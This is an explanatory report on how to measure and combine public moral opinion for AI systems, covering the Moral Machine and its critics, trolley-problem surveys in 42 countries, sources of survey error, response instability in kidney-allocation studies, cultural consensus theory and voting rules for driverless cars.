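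This is reassuring about those four characteristics in one country, but it can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as an interest in driverless cars or a willingness to play a game about who should die in a crash. The team also pointed out that countries' results match known cultural differences. For instance, the more a country differs culturally from the United States, the more its Moral Machine preferences differ from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). But if every country's sample contained too many young men, the comparisons between countries could still be accurate while the preferences measured in each were too strong or too weak. Problems of sampling and question wording affect any measurement of consensus, and this sample is an unusually clear case.

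### Trolley problems in 42 countries

The website also had a "Classic" mode with three versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about sacrificing one person to save five. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people who had responded to all three.

In Switch, a man can divert a runaway boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and they survive only because the one person's body stops the boxcar. In Footbridge, the man has to push a large person off a bridge into the boxcar's path, so he uses physical force, and that person's death is the means of saving the others.

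| Version | Average share choosing the sacrifice |
|---|---|
| Switch | 81% |
| Loop | 72% |
| Footbridge | 51% |

All 42 countries shared this order. They differed in how readily people accepted the sacrifice, most of all in Footbridge. Americans accepted sacrifices much more often than people in China or Japan. Awad and colleagues warn that this comparison exaggerates the gap between East and West, because the United States is among the most accepting Western countries and China and Japan are among the least accepting Eastern ones.

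Among the 23 countries with data on how easily people form new relationships, acceptance of sacrifice was higher where this was easier (correlations between 0.56 and 0.67). Awad and colleagues suggest that endorsing a sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy, which does more harm where friends are hard to replace, but a correlation between countries can't establish that explanation.

Awad and colleagues attribute the shared order to basic cognitive processes, because it appears in every country. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this inference, although it cites a study of 45 countries with broadly similar results. The sample is again a limitation, since 75% of those who completed a survey were men and 75% were younger than 32.

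The shared order is of limited use to a developer. People nearly everywhere find pushing someone harder to accept than flipping a switch, but an average of 51% doesn't settle whether the man should push. A machine that has to act in a Footbridge case must decide that. Korinek and Balwit's point about partial agreement applies here, because people can agree on how two cases compare without agreeing on what to do in one of them.

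### The German rule on age

Awad and colleagues compared their results with the rules that a German government commission proposed in 2017, which they described as the only official guidelines of their kind at the time. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, and so did the website's visitors. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, and visitors strongly favoured saving the many.

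Rule 9 also prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, which clashes with the preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest in the data. Awad and colleagues wrote that policymakers need not follow public opinion on sparing children, or on favouring women, athletes or executives. But they thought a government that gave children no special status would have to explain why, and would face a strong backlash the first time a car sacrificed a child.

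Awad and colleagues therefore argued that policymakers and manufacturers should know about public preferences, partly because they affect whether people will accept self-driving cars, but that these preferences need not be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy". They called the three strongest preferences building blocks for discussion, even if policymakers ended up rejecting them.

Near the end of the paper, Awad and colleagues went further and described machine ethics as a chance to decide "as a community" what is right, and then to make machines follow those preferences unerringly. The two positions are compatible if the community decides after a debate and the website's data are only the start of that debate. No survey can answer whether developers should have to follow a settled public preference.

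### Did forced choices hide a wish for equal treatment?

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which group would die and could not say that the car should ignore age or gender. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that this format produced the apparent preference for treating people unequally.

In their first study, they surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples chosen to resemble the two populations, and randomly assigned each person one of two versions of the questions. The first version offered two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men, and its results closely matched the Moral Machine's. The second added an option to treat both groups equally. When given two options, 87.7% of people chose to save women, but when given three, 97.9% chose equal treatment.

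Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. About 80% chose to treat children and elderly people equally.

The "treat equally" option might have been popular only because it didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study with 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature being tested. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

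In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One made decisions using features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk. The other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. They chose the first car 89.9% of the time.

Bigman and Gray also asked what would happen if the website forced people to choose between black and white victims. The totals might reveal racial bias, but nobody should infer that the public wants racist cars.

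#### The reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, agreed that the method affects the result and that visitors could not explicitly ask for equal treatment. But they argued that people who wanted the car to ignore age could have chosen on other grounds, and that if millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero.

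They also objected to the wording of the equality option, which could just as accurately have read that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The second study used less favourable wording than the first, and support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. It also used a different kind of sample, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.

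Their new evidence came from an unpublished part of the website. After 13 dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each factor, such as one between a baby and an elderly person. The midpoint meant equal treatment. The table compares the three methods.

| Factor | Website dilemmas | Surveys with an equality option | Website sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | Strongly for humans | Not asked | For humans |
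| More or fewer lives | Strongly for more | Equality not the top answer | For more |
| Young or old | Strongly for the young | About 80% for equality | For the young |
| Lawful or unlawful | Moderately for the lawful | Equality first, then 53.1% for the lawful | For the lawful |
| High or low status | For high status | 84.7% for ignoring it (second study) | Equality most common |
| Women or men | For women | 97.9%, then 92.6%, for equality | Equality most common |
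| Fit or large | For the fit | 88.8% for ignoring it (second study) | Equality most common |

The sliders have weaknesses too. Each one started at a position estimated from the visitor's forced choices, which may have influenced where people left it. More than 99% of the visitors who saw the sliders moved at least one, and the results come from these 585,531 people. The results were similar when the team counted, for each slider, only the people who had moved it. The sample was still self-selected, and everyone in it had just made 13 decisions about who should die.

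#### What survives

The preference for saving more lives holds across every method, and the preference for humans over pets holds across both methods that tested it. The preference for high-status people does not hold, and Awad and colleagues accept that it probably reflects an implicit bias that visitors would not want a car to act on. For gender and fitness, the surveys and the sliders both suggest that people prefer equal treatment.

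Awad and colleagues' argument that visitors could have ignored age is probably weaker than it looks. If 80% of visitors had ignored age and the other 20% had always spared the young, the effect would have been 0.2, but they found 0.49. Many people who prefer equal treatment must therefore favour the young when they have to choose. Differences between the samples are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Bigman and Gray got results like the Moral Machine's when they gave their own respondents only two options.

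These answers can be consistent. A person may think a car should have no rule about age and still save the child when forced to choose. Bigman and Gray's question is closer to a regulator's problem, because a regulator writes rules. By their figures, the public in two countries agrees with the German commission about age, which largely removes the clash with Rule 9. But they didn't survey Germans, and their third study can't show what people think about age alone, because it bundled age with gender and status. Someone who wanted to protect children but objected to favouring the rich would probably have chosen the car that ignored all three.

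The dispute matters for any attempt to match consensus, because a developer could draw opposite conclusions about age from the same public, depending on how the questions are asked. Other researchers used the published data to train a voting system to choose for the car, and any effect of the question format on the answers carries over into such a system.

### Has anyone asked the public again?

Matching consensus as it changes would require at least two comparable measurements. Nobody appears to have published a second wave of the Moral Machine that puts the same dilemmas to a comparable sample of the public. The 2018 paper pools 18 months of answers into one result. Comparing the early months with the later ones would be a poor substitute, because the team added nine languages between November 2016 and March 2017, which changed the mix of visitors.

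The two-option version of Bigman and Gray's first study, from April 2019, comes closest to repeating the Moral Machine. It gave similar results, but with simpler questions and a different kind of sample. It therefore helps check the method but doesn't measure how opinion changed.

Later surveys about driverless cars ask different questions from the Moral Machine's. *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,032 Koreans on how a car's ethical programming, liability for accidents and safety record affect their willingness to adopt it. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025), Gros, Kester and colleagues turn survey answers into a formula for a car to use. If either survey's results differed from the Moral Machine's, nobody could tell how much of the difference was due to changing opinion.

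Moral views on these dilemmas may be changing. In their trolley study, Awad and colleagues cite research in which acceptance of sacrifices like Footbridge has risen steadily over recent decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. They add that the high acceptance in their own data could also reflect who was in their sample.

### Language models on the same dilemmas

Researchers have tested language models on the dilemmas more often than they have surveyed the public again. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most answered 10,000 text versions of the dilemmas, while models that reason at length before answering answered 5,000.

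Takemoto calculated the same nine effects for each model and measured how far they were from the human ones:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9} (m_k - h_k)^2}$$

Here $m_k$ is the model's effect for factor $k$, and $h_k$ is the effect for the website's visitors. A model that ignored age but matched the visitors on every other factor would have a distance of 0.49.

Larger models were closer to the human results. On average, distance was proportional to $S^{-0.10}$, where $S$ is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger was about 21% closer. Size explained about half of the variation in distance between models. Models that reason at length were also closer, and the difference was greater among smaller models. After accounting for size, Takemoto detected no effect of release date.

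A smaller distance is not clearly better, given the dispute over forced choices. A model that followed the German rule on age, or treated rich and poor alike, would score as further from human preferences, even though most people in Bigman and Gray's surveys wanted that. The human figures also date from 2016 and 2017 and come mostly from Western participants, as Takemoto acknowledges. A model with a distance of zero would match the choices the website's visitors made in those years, but the test couldn't show whether it had kept up with changes in opinion since then.

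The models' answers may also be unstable. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an experiment of Takemoto's on a small model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and got almost identical results. When they changed the labels on the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model either gave no usable answer or nearly always chose (B), and most of its apparent preferences reversed. They also found that Takemoto's program had distributed the factors unevenly between the two labels, so a habit of picking one label could look like a moral preference. With balanced data, some models had no significant preference on several factors, and small changes in wording shifted the preferences of every model they tested.

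Takemoto's larger study builds on the same framework. He expects other prompts to change the numbers but not the overall trend. Something other than improving moral judgement could still explain the trend. A model that answers at random has effects near zero on all nine factors, far from the human figures. Larger models may come closer partly because they answer the question consistently, however its options are labelled.

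## How can a measurement of consensus go wrong?

Any survey of opinion can have an unrepresentative sample or badly chosen answer options. The Moral Machine's visitors, for example, were mostly young men, and its dilemmas offered only two answers. People can also misjudge what their neighbours think, hide their own views, or answer the same question differently a few days later. Depending on the error, a society can look more united or more divided than it is, so a developer who wants to match societal consensus needs to know which errors are present.

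### Unrepresentative samples

A large sample doesn't make up for an unrepresentative one. In spring 2021, two very large online surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. One recruited about 250,000 people a week through Facebook, and the other, run by the US Census Bureau, collected about 75,000 answers every two weeks. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared both with the official count of vaccinated people. In May, the Facebook survey's estimate was 17 percentage points too high and the Census Bureau's was 14 points too high. The news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos ran a third survey of about 1,000 people at a time, drawn from a panel that Ipsos had recruited through randomly chosen postal addresses. Its estimate was off by about 4 points.

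Bradley and colleagues use a formula that splits a survey's error into three parts:

$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

The left side is the gap between the survey's average and the true average. $N$ is the size of the population, $n$ is the number of respondents, and $\sigma$ measures how much people differ on the question, which for a yes-or-no question is at most 0.5. $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person takes part. With roughly 255 million American adults and 250,000 respondents, the square root is about 32. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, a correlation of 0.01 produces an error of 0.01 × 32 × 0.5, or 16 percentage points.

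Random selection keeps this correlation close to zero, so a small random sample can be more accurate than a huge self-selected one. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey in April 2021 was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people.

Weighting, which Awad and colleagues used to check their American results, only partly corrects for an unrepresentative sample. The Facebook survey's weights left out education and race, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. The Census Bureau's weights included both, but its estimate of vaccine uptake was still more than 10 points too high in late May. People who answer surveys can differ from people of the same age, race and education who don't, and Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship was one such difference.

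The errors also grew, from a few points in January to 14 and 17 points in May. The bias therefore did not cancel out when comparing the two dates, and the biased surveys got the rate of change wrong too.

Survey errors are often larger for smaller groups. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes a test of six online samples of about 5,000 American adults each. Three came from panels recruited at random, and three were opt-in samples of people who had volunteered or clicked on an advertisement. Pew weighted all six in the same way and compared them with 28 facts known from government data, such as voter turnout.

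| Group | Average error, random panels | Average error, opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 2.6 points | 5.8 points |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 3.6 points | 11.2 points |
| Hispanic adults | 3.6 points | 10.8 points |

*Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) notes that the answers of some subgroups in Pew's opt-in samples remained highly biased after weighting. A developer who requires agreement across groups would rely on these subgroup answers. The three random panels had errors too, overestimating turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points because people who take part in politics are also more willing to join panels.

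Some respondents hardly read the questions. In Pew's opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered "Yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the random panels. Suppose 8% of a sample says "Yes" to everything and 95% of the others reject some practice. If the question is whether to allow the practice, only about 87% will answer "No", which hides a real 90% supermajority. If the question is whether to ban it, about 95% will answer "Yes".

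Chatbots may soon add to the problem. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human. It flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from older scripts rather than chatbots. When the researchers had three chatbots take the survey, the chatbots outperformed people on nearly every quality measure, so the usual checks for careless answers would miss them. Prolific, a company that sells survey samples, paid for the study and built the detector. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots can infiltrate surveys, objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't shared the detector.

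### Question wording and missing answers

Leaving out a neutral option can matter as much as leaving out the "treat equally" option did in the dispute over the Moral Machine. Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, analysed a survey whose answers ran from 1 (most negative) to 4 (most positive), with no midpoint. They also cite a 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe in which 41% of American adults supported developing AI, 22% opposed it and 28% were neutral. On a scale without a midpoint, the neutral 28% would have to choose a side or skip the question. If they all chose support, 69% would be in favour. If they all chose opposition, 50% would be against and 41% in favour.

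Most people in the 2018 survey also said that AI needs careful management. A developer could therefore report either a divided public or a broad consensus, depending on which question they used to measure opinion about AI.

Forced-choice questions also hide doubt. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six were unsure of some of their judgements, and some noted that more information about the patients might change their decision. Four changed their opinions during the conversation. A survey that records only "Patient A" or "Patient B" stores a hesitant choice and a firm one as the same answer. Twenty interviews are too few to estimate how common such doubts are.

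### People misjudge what others think

People can share a consensus without knowing it exists. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) anonymously surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, and 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men attended in groups of 30 from the same area and knew about half of the others in the room. When the researchers paid them to guess the others' answers, about three-quarters guessed too low. In a national sample of about 1,500 men, 82% agreed and 92% underestimated the agreement.

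Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most people privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite. Bursztyn and colleagues give an American example from 1968, when most white Americans substantially overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation. In Saudi Arabia, misjudgements were small among men who often discussed women's work with friends and relatives, and very large among men who rarely did.

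The mistake affected what people did. Bursztyn and colleagues told a random half of the Riyadh men the true level of support in their group, then offered all the men a choice between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching app. The app was chosen by 32% of the informed men and 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others, and 6% reported that their wives had interviewed for one, compared with 1%. The study was too small to detect a change in how many wives had jobs.

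A developer could mismeasure this consensus in two ways. Asking people what their society accepts would understate acceptance, because respondents would repeat their own underestimates. Inferring the norm from behaviour would be worse, because only 4% of the men in the national sample had a wife who worked outside the home. An AI system built on either measurement might tell a Saudi woman that her society disapproved of her taking a job.

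Even an accurate measurement shows consensus only on the question asked. Agreement that women should be allowed to work, for example, doesn't imply agreement about mothers of small children. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh that reused two of Bursztyn and colleagues' questions. The results largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working, but the pattern was markedly different for three questions about the effects on the family.

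### People hide their views

The Saudi figures would be wrong if men had told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this with a list experiment. One group of respondents sees a list of policy positions and reports only how many they support. Another group does the same with the sensitive position added to the list. To use invented numbers, if the groups support 2.1 and 2.9 positions on average, the difference implies that 80% of people support the added position, although nobody has revealed their own answer. The Saudi experiment gave 80%, close to the 82% from the direct question, so the men were probably not hiding much.

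The method estimates the share of the whole group that holds a view by subtracting one average from another, so it is less precise than asking the same number of people directly. It also cannot identify which individuals hold the view.

In other places people do hide their views. The economist Timur Kuran used the term *preference falsification* for publicly stating a preference that differs from one's private preference because of what is socially acceptable. Bursztyn and colleagues cite his work on the late Soviet regime, which many people opposed while believing that others supported it.

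Hidden opposition can surface suddenly. Suppose all 100 people in a town privately oppose a custom but are afraid to say so. Five of them will speak against it whatever happens. Another 15 will join once 10 people have spoken, 30 more once 20 have, and the last 50 once 50 have. As things stand, only five people ever speak, so the custom appears to have 95% support.

Then a scandal makes five of the 15 willing to speak without waiting. Ten people are now speaking, which is enough to bring in the other ten in that group. That makes 20, which brings in the next 30, and those 50 bring in everyone else. Apparent support falls from 95% to zero, even though nobody has changed their mind about the custom.

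A developer who measured consensus from newspapers, social media or surveys that people didn't trust to be anonymous would have recorded 95% support until the collapse, however often they measured. The only early warning would have been a gap between public statements and a more private measurement.

### The same person gives different answers

Even honest respondents in a perfect sample may answer the same question differently on another occasion. How often they do so is usually called response instability. In most surveys that developers use to teach AI systems moral preferences, respondents answer each question only once, so developers can't detect this instability.

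*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether people give the same answer when asked the same moral question again. In two studies, of 30 and 82 people, participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They attended up to ten sessions over two weeks, and some pairs of patients were repeated in every session. On controversial pairs, people changed their answers about 10–18% of the time. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, the rate in the larger study was about 1%. In that study people also had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases, so few of the changes were slips.

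#### The kidney study

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger version in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), published in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in 2026. The results include only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Those who stayed may have been more careful than those who left, so the public's views could be less stable than the results indicate.

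Each session had 60 choices between two patients and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were on average 45 hours apart. Eight facts described each patient:

- the number of children who depended on them
- the years of life they would gain
- how much they drank before their diagnosis
- their past violent crimes
- their level of obesity
- how many hours a week they could work after the transplant
- their years on the waiting list
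- the chance that their body would reject the kidney

Six pairs came back twice in every session, with the patients and facts in a new order so that people wouldn't recognise them. In the two easiest pairs, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four facts favoured each patient.

Keswani and colleagues measured how stable a person was on each repeated pair as

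$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{times the person gave their more common answer}}{\text{times the pair appeared}}$$

Instability is one minus stability. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose Patient A eight times has a stability of 80% and an instability of 20%. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the six pairs and was higher for pairs with harder trade-offs.

These figures are larger than they look. If a person's answers vary at random around an 80% preference for Patient A, any two answers will differ 32% of the time. The measure also compares each answer with whichever one the person gave more often, so somebody who answered six times by tossing a coin would score about 34% on average, not 50%. An instability of 20% is therefore more than half of what random guessing would produce.

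#### Model instability

People can also change how they decide. To detect this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, estimating how much weight the person gave to each of the eight facts. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random pairs and calculated

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

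Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.7. Stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation of −0.12).

Model instability can arise even if a person's weights stay the same, because a model fitted to 60 choices is uncertain and would differ somewhat between two sessions. The models also add up the facts in a simple way, while half of the people in the 20 interviews used cut-offs or other rules that such models represent badly.

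Keswani and colleagues divided the participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups.

| Group | People | How they decided over time |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable model | 147 | Relied increasingly on the fact they considered most important |
| Stable answers, unstable model | 49 | Did the same, but started with a more complex method |
| Unstable answers, stable model | 55 | Used many facts throughout, with little change |
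| Unstable answers, unstable model | 153 | Used the most facts and kept changing their weights |

#### Effects on AI predictions

The researchers then trained AI models to predict the participants' choices. Two kinds of model learned from one person's answers at a time, and a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, an early language model, learned from everyone's. All of them did worse on the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than on the 147 who were stable on both. The gap in error rates was 16 percentage points for one of the individual models and 5 points for GPT-2, which had higher error rates for every group.

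Part of this gap is unavoidable. If somebody picks their less common answer 20% of the time at random, even a perfect model of that person will be wrong about 20% of the time. But when Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, in three of four tests its error rate for the least stable group rose with the number of choices made since training. Random variation alone wouldn't produce that trend.

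#### Which changes should count?

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in people's moral views and ignore arbitrary ones. A participant deciding who should get a kidney might at first favour the patient with the most years to gain, then decide after several sessions that a long wait deserves more weight. That is a considered view, and a system that kept using the old one would no longer represent the participant. If the participant had instead chosen differently because they were tired, updating the system would let fatigue influence who gets a kidney.

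Fatigue and a real change of mind can produce the same data. The people who came to rely on fewer facts may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Giving more weight to recent answers suits a real change of mind, but it makes the system worse if those answers are careless. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone, and need to ask people for their reasons.

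They also found that people's answers were less stable when they found a pair difficult and when they used more facts, and they take this as evidence that instability isn't just random noise. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because someone who weighed the facts identically every time, with a small random error, would also change their answers most often on close cases.

Participants in the study were members of the public judging imaginary patients. The study also lasted about eight days, so it can't show how moral views change over years, and an updated system would have to follow those changes.

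#### What instability does to a poll

Boerstler and colleagues studied individuals and didn't test whether instability affects the overall result. Some of it will cancel out, but not all. Take a society in which 70% of people have a settled preference for one answer, and everyone gives their less common answer 15% of the time. A single poll will then find

$$0.70 \times 0.85 + 0.30 \times 0.15 = 0.64$$

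The poll puts support at 64%, so there seems to be no two-thirds supermajority. Asking each person three times and taking their most common answer would raise the figure to about 68%. Random instability therefore makes contested questions look more evenly split than they are. The error is much smaller where agreement is strong. With 95% support and 1% instability, as on Boerstler and colleagues' uncontroversial pairs, one poll would show 94%.

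### Testing whether a shared set of answers exists

A percentage on one question can't show whether a society has a common outlook or several competing ones. Cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced in 1986, uses the pattern of agreement across many questions. They designed it for researchers who ask members of a community about its beliefs without knowing the answers themselves. If everyone is drawing on the same set of answers, people who know them well will often agree with one another, so the researcher can work out both the shared answers and how well each person knows them.

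In the simplest version, with yes-or-no questions, person $i$ knows the shared answer with probability $D_i$ and otherwise guesses. Two people give the same answer if both know it, and half of the time when at least one is guessing. Their rate of matching answers is therefore

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1 + D_i D_j}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 2M_{ij} - 1 = D_i D_j$$

Suppose Ann and Ben match on 86% of a long questionnaire, Ann and Cara on 77%, and Ben and Cara on 74%. The corrected agreements, $2M - 1$, are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying Ann's two corrected agreements and dividing by the third gives the square of her score $D$, 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, so her score is 0.9. Dividing her agreements with Ben and Cara by 0.9 gives scores of 0.8 for Ben and 0.6 for Cara.

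The shared answers come from a weighted vote, in which each person's vote has weight $\ln\frac{1+D}{1-D}$. The weight is 2.94 for Ann, 2.20 for Ben and 1.39 for Cara. If Ann says "yes" to a question and the other two say "no", "no" wins by 3.58 to 2.94 and has about a 65% probability of being the shared answer.

All of this assumes that a single key exists, and the theory includes a test for this. The researcher makes a table of the corrected agreement between each pair of respondents and calculates its eigenvalues, which measure how much of the pattern each underlying factor explains. If there is one key, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the second, and a common rule of thumb is at least three times as large. The following example has four people, two from each of two groups, all with $D = 0.8$.

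| Matches within each group | Matches between groups | First two eigenvalues | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 82% | 2.56 and 0 | One shared set of answers |
| 82% | 65% | 1.88 and 0.68 | Ratio of 2.8, just short of the usual cut-off |
| 82% | 50% | 1.28 and 1.28 | Two separate sets of answers |

The theory suits factual beliefs better than moral ones. Its model treats a person who departs from the shared answers as someone who doesn't know them. That is reasonable when the question is which plants a community uses as medicine, but a person who dissents on assisted dying usually knows what the majority thinks. Finding one shared set of answers also doesn't show that those answers are right.

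#### Four outlooks on responsible AI

Gürkan and Suchow applied the theory to a survey of 2,105 American adults from September 2021. The 62 questions covered the risks and benefits of AI, which uses of it are responsible, and whom people trust to oversee it. The eigenvalue test works poorly when many answers are missing, so they used a statistical model that estimates the number of shared outlooks from the data.

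It found four outlooks instead of one. By the paper's counts, 1,217 people shared the largest, which is 58% of the sample (the paper prints 55.3%), and the others had 504, 218 and 166. The groups differed most on automating manufacturing jobs. On a scale from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), their shared answers were 0.18, 0.75, 0.02 and 0.94, from the largest group to the smallest. The average, weighted by group size, is about 0.36, and even the closest group, the largest, is much more negative than that. A developer who aimed for the average would match an opinion that hardly anyone holds.

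All but the smallest group were strongly concerned about a lack of transparency in how AI systems make decisions. Age, gender and location did little to predict a person's outlook, so a developer who checked for agreement only across demographic groups could have missed these differences in outlook.

The two smallest groups need caution because one gave answers near 0 on very different questions and the other gave answers near 1. The same pattern would appear if some people ticked the same end of the scale throughout. Models of this type allow for individual response habits, which may remove some of this effect but perhaps not all. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and Americans have had far more experience of AI since.

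### What a careful measurement would report

Bradley and colleagues could measure the error in the vaccine surveys because an official count existed. No such count exists for moral opinions, but researchers can include some factual questions with known answers to see how far off their sample is, and publish enough detail for others to judge the rest of the survey. This table uses invented entries for a survey on whether hospitals should consider past crimes when allocating kidneys.

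| What to report | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Population, date and recruitment | Canadian adults, March 2026; 2,000 people from randomly chosen addresses; 12% of those invited took part |
| Error on questions with known answers | 2.5 points on average; 4 points for people under 30 |
| Wording and all answer options | "Should hospitals consider a patient's past crimes?" No 68%, yes 17%, depends 9%, unsure 6% |
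| Result with different wording | "Should past crimes ever lower a patient's priority?" No 63% |
| What people think others believe | Average guess: 45% say no |
| Check for hidden views | List experiment: 66% say no, give or take 8 points |
| Stability | 11% changed their answer two weeks later; a third of them gave a reason |
| Division between groups | At least 58% say no in every province; one group of about 15% disagrees with the rest on most related questions |

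A developer could safely conclude from these results that most Canadians oppose considering past crimes, but not that a two-thirds supermajority does. The 68% figure exceeds two-thirds by less than the average error on known facts, and the second wording gives 63%. The developer would also need to look more closely at the group of 15% before calling the result a consensus across Canadian society, because that group may reject the majority's reasons as well as its answer.

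## How can many people's judgements be combined into one output?

A good survey shows how opinion in a society is distributed, but an AI system usually has to produce one output. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's judgements into one collective judgement. Voting rules are familiar examples. Averaging people's preferences and training a reward model on their choices are also aggregation rules, although developers seldom describe them that way.

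### Three winners from one set of votes

Suppose 100 people rank three replies that a chatbot could give to a question about assisted dying.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

Four common rules produce three different winners:

- Plurality elects the reply with the most first places, which is A with 40.
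- Instant runoff drops the reply with the fewest first places and passes its votes to those voters' next choice. B drops out, its 25 votes go to C, and C beats A by 60 to 40.
- The Borda count gives a reply two points for each first place and one for each second place. B gets 125 points, C gets 95 and A gets 80.
- Pairwise majority compares the replies two at a time. B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35.

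Plurality voting picks a reply that 60 people rank last, and instant runoff picks one that would lose to B by a wide margin in a direct vote. B looks closest to a consensus because nobody ranks it last, but only 25 people rank it first. Rankings also don't show whether anyone finds a reply acceptable. The 75 people who rank B second might all be content with it, or might just dislike it less than the reply they rank last.

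Pairwise majority can also fail to produce a winner. If three people rank the replies ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

### A voting system for driverless cars

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the Moral Machine's data to build a four-step system that could make ethical choices for a self-driving car. They quote Dwork and colleagues' idea of an approximation that society agrees on, and ask how society could agree when even ethicists can't. They argue that it doesn't have to, because a computer can combine differing opinions.

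1. Collect comparisons. The team used 18,254,285 choices that 1,303,778 people had made on the website, about 14 each.
2. Model each voter. The team described every outcome by 23 features, such as the number of elderly men who would die and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. For each voter, they estimated 23 weights that best explained that person's choices.
3. Summarise the models. They averaged all 1.3 million sets of weights into one.
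4. Vote at runtime. A car facing a dilemma would use the summary to work out how the voters would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule to those rankings.

The third step saves time, since a car with failed brakes has no time to run 1.3 million models. The fourth step applies only when every technical way of avoiding the crash has failed and the law doesn't settle what to do.

In the second step, a voter with weights $\beta$ gives an outcome with features $x$ an average value of $\beta \cdot x$. The voter's actual judgement varies randomly around that value, by the same amount for every outcome. The probability of choosing $x$ over $z$ is then

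$$\Pr(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a difference in value into a probability. Equal values give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 84%.

#### Why the choice of rule stops mattering

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once they have the summary model. If outcome $a$ has a higher average value than outcome $b$, any ranking that puts $a$ above $b$ is at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped. Every rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for moving up in the rankings will then elect the outcome with the highest average value, alone or in a tie. Plurality and the Borda count both qualify. The car can therefore pick that outcome without holding a vote.

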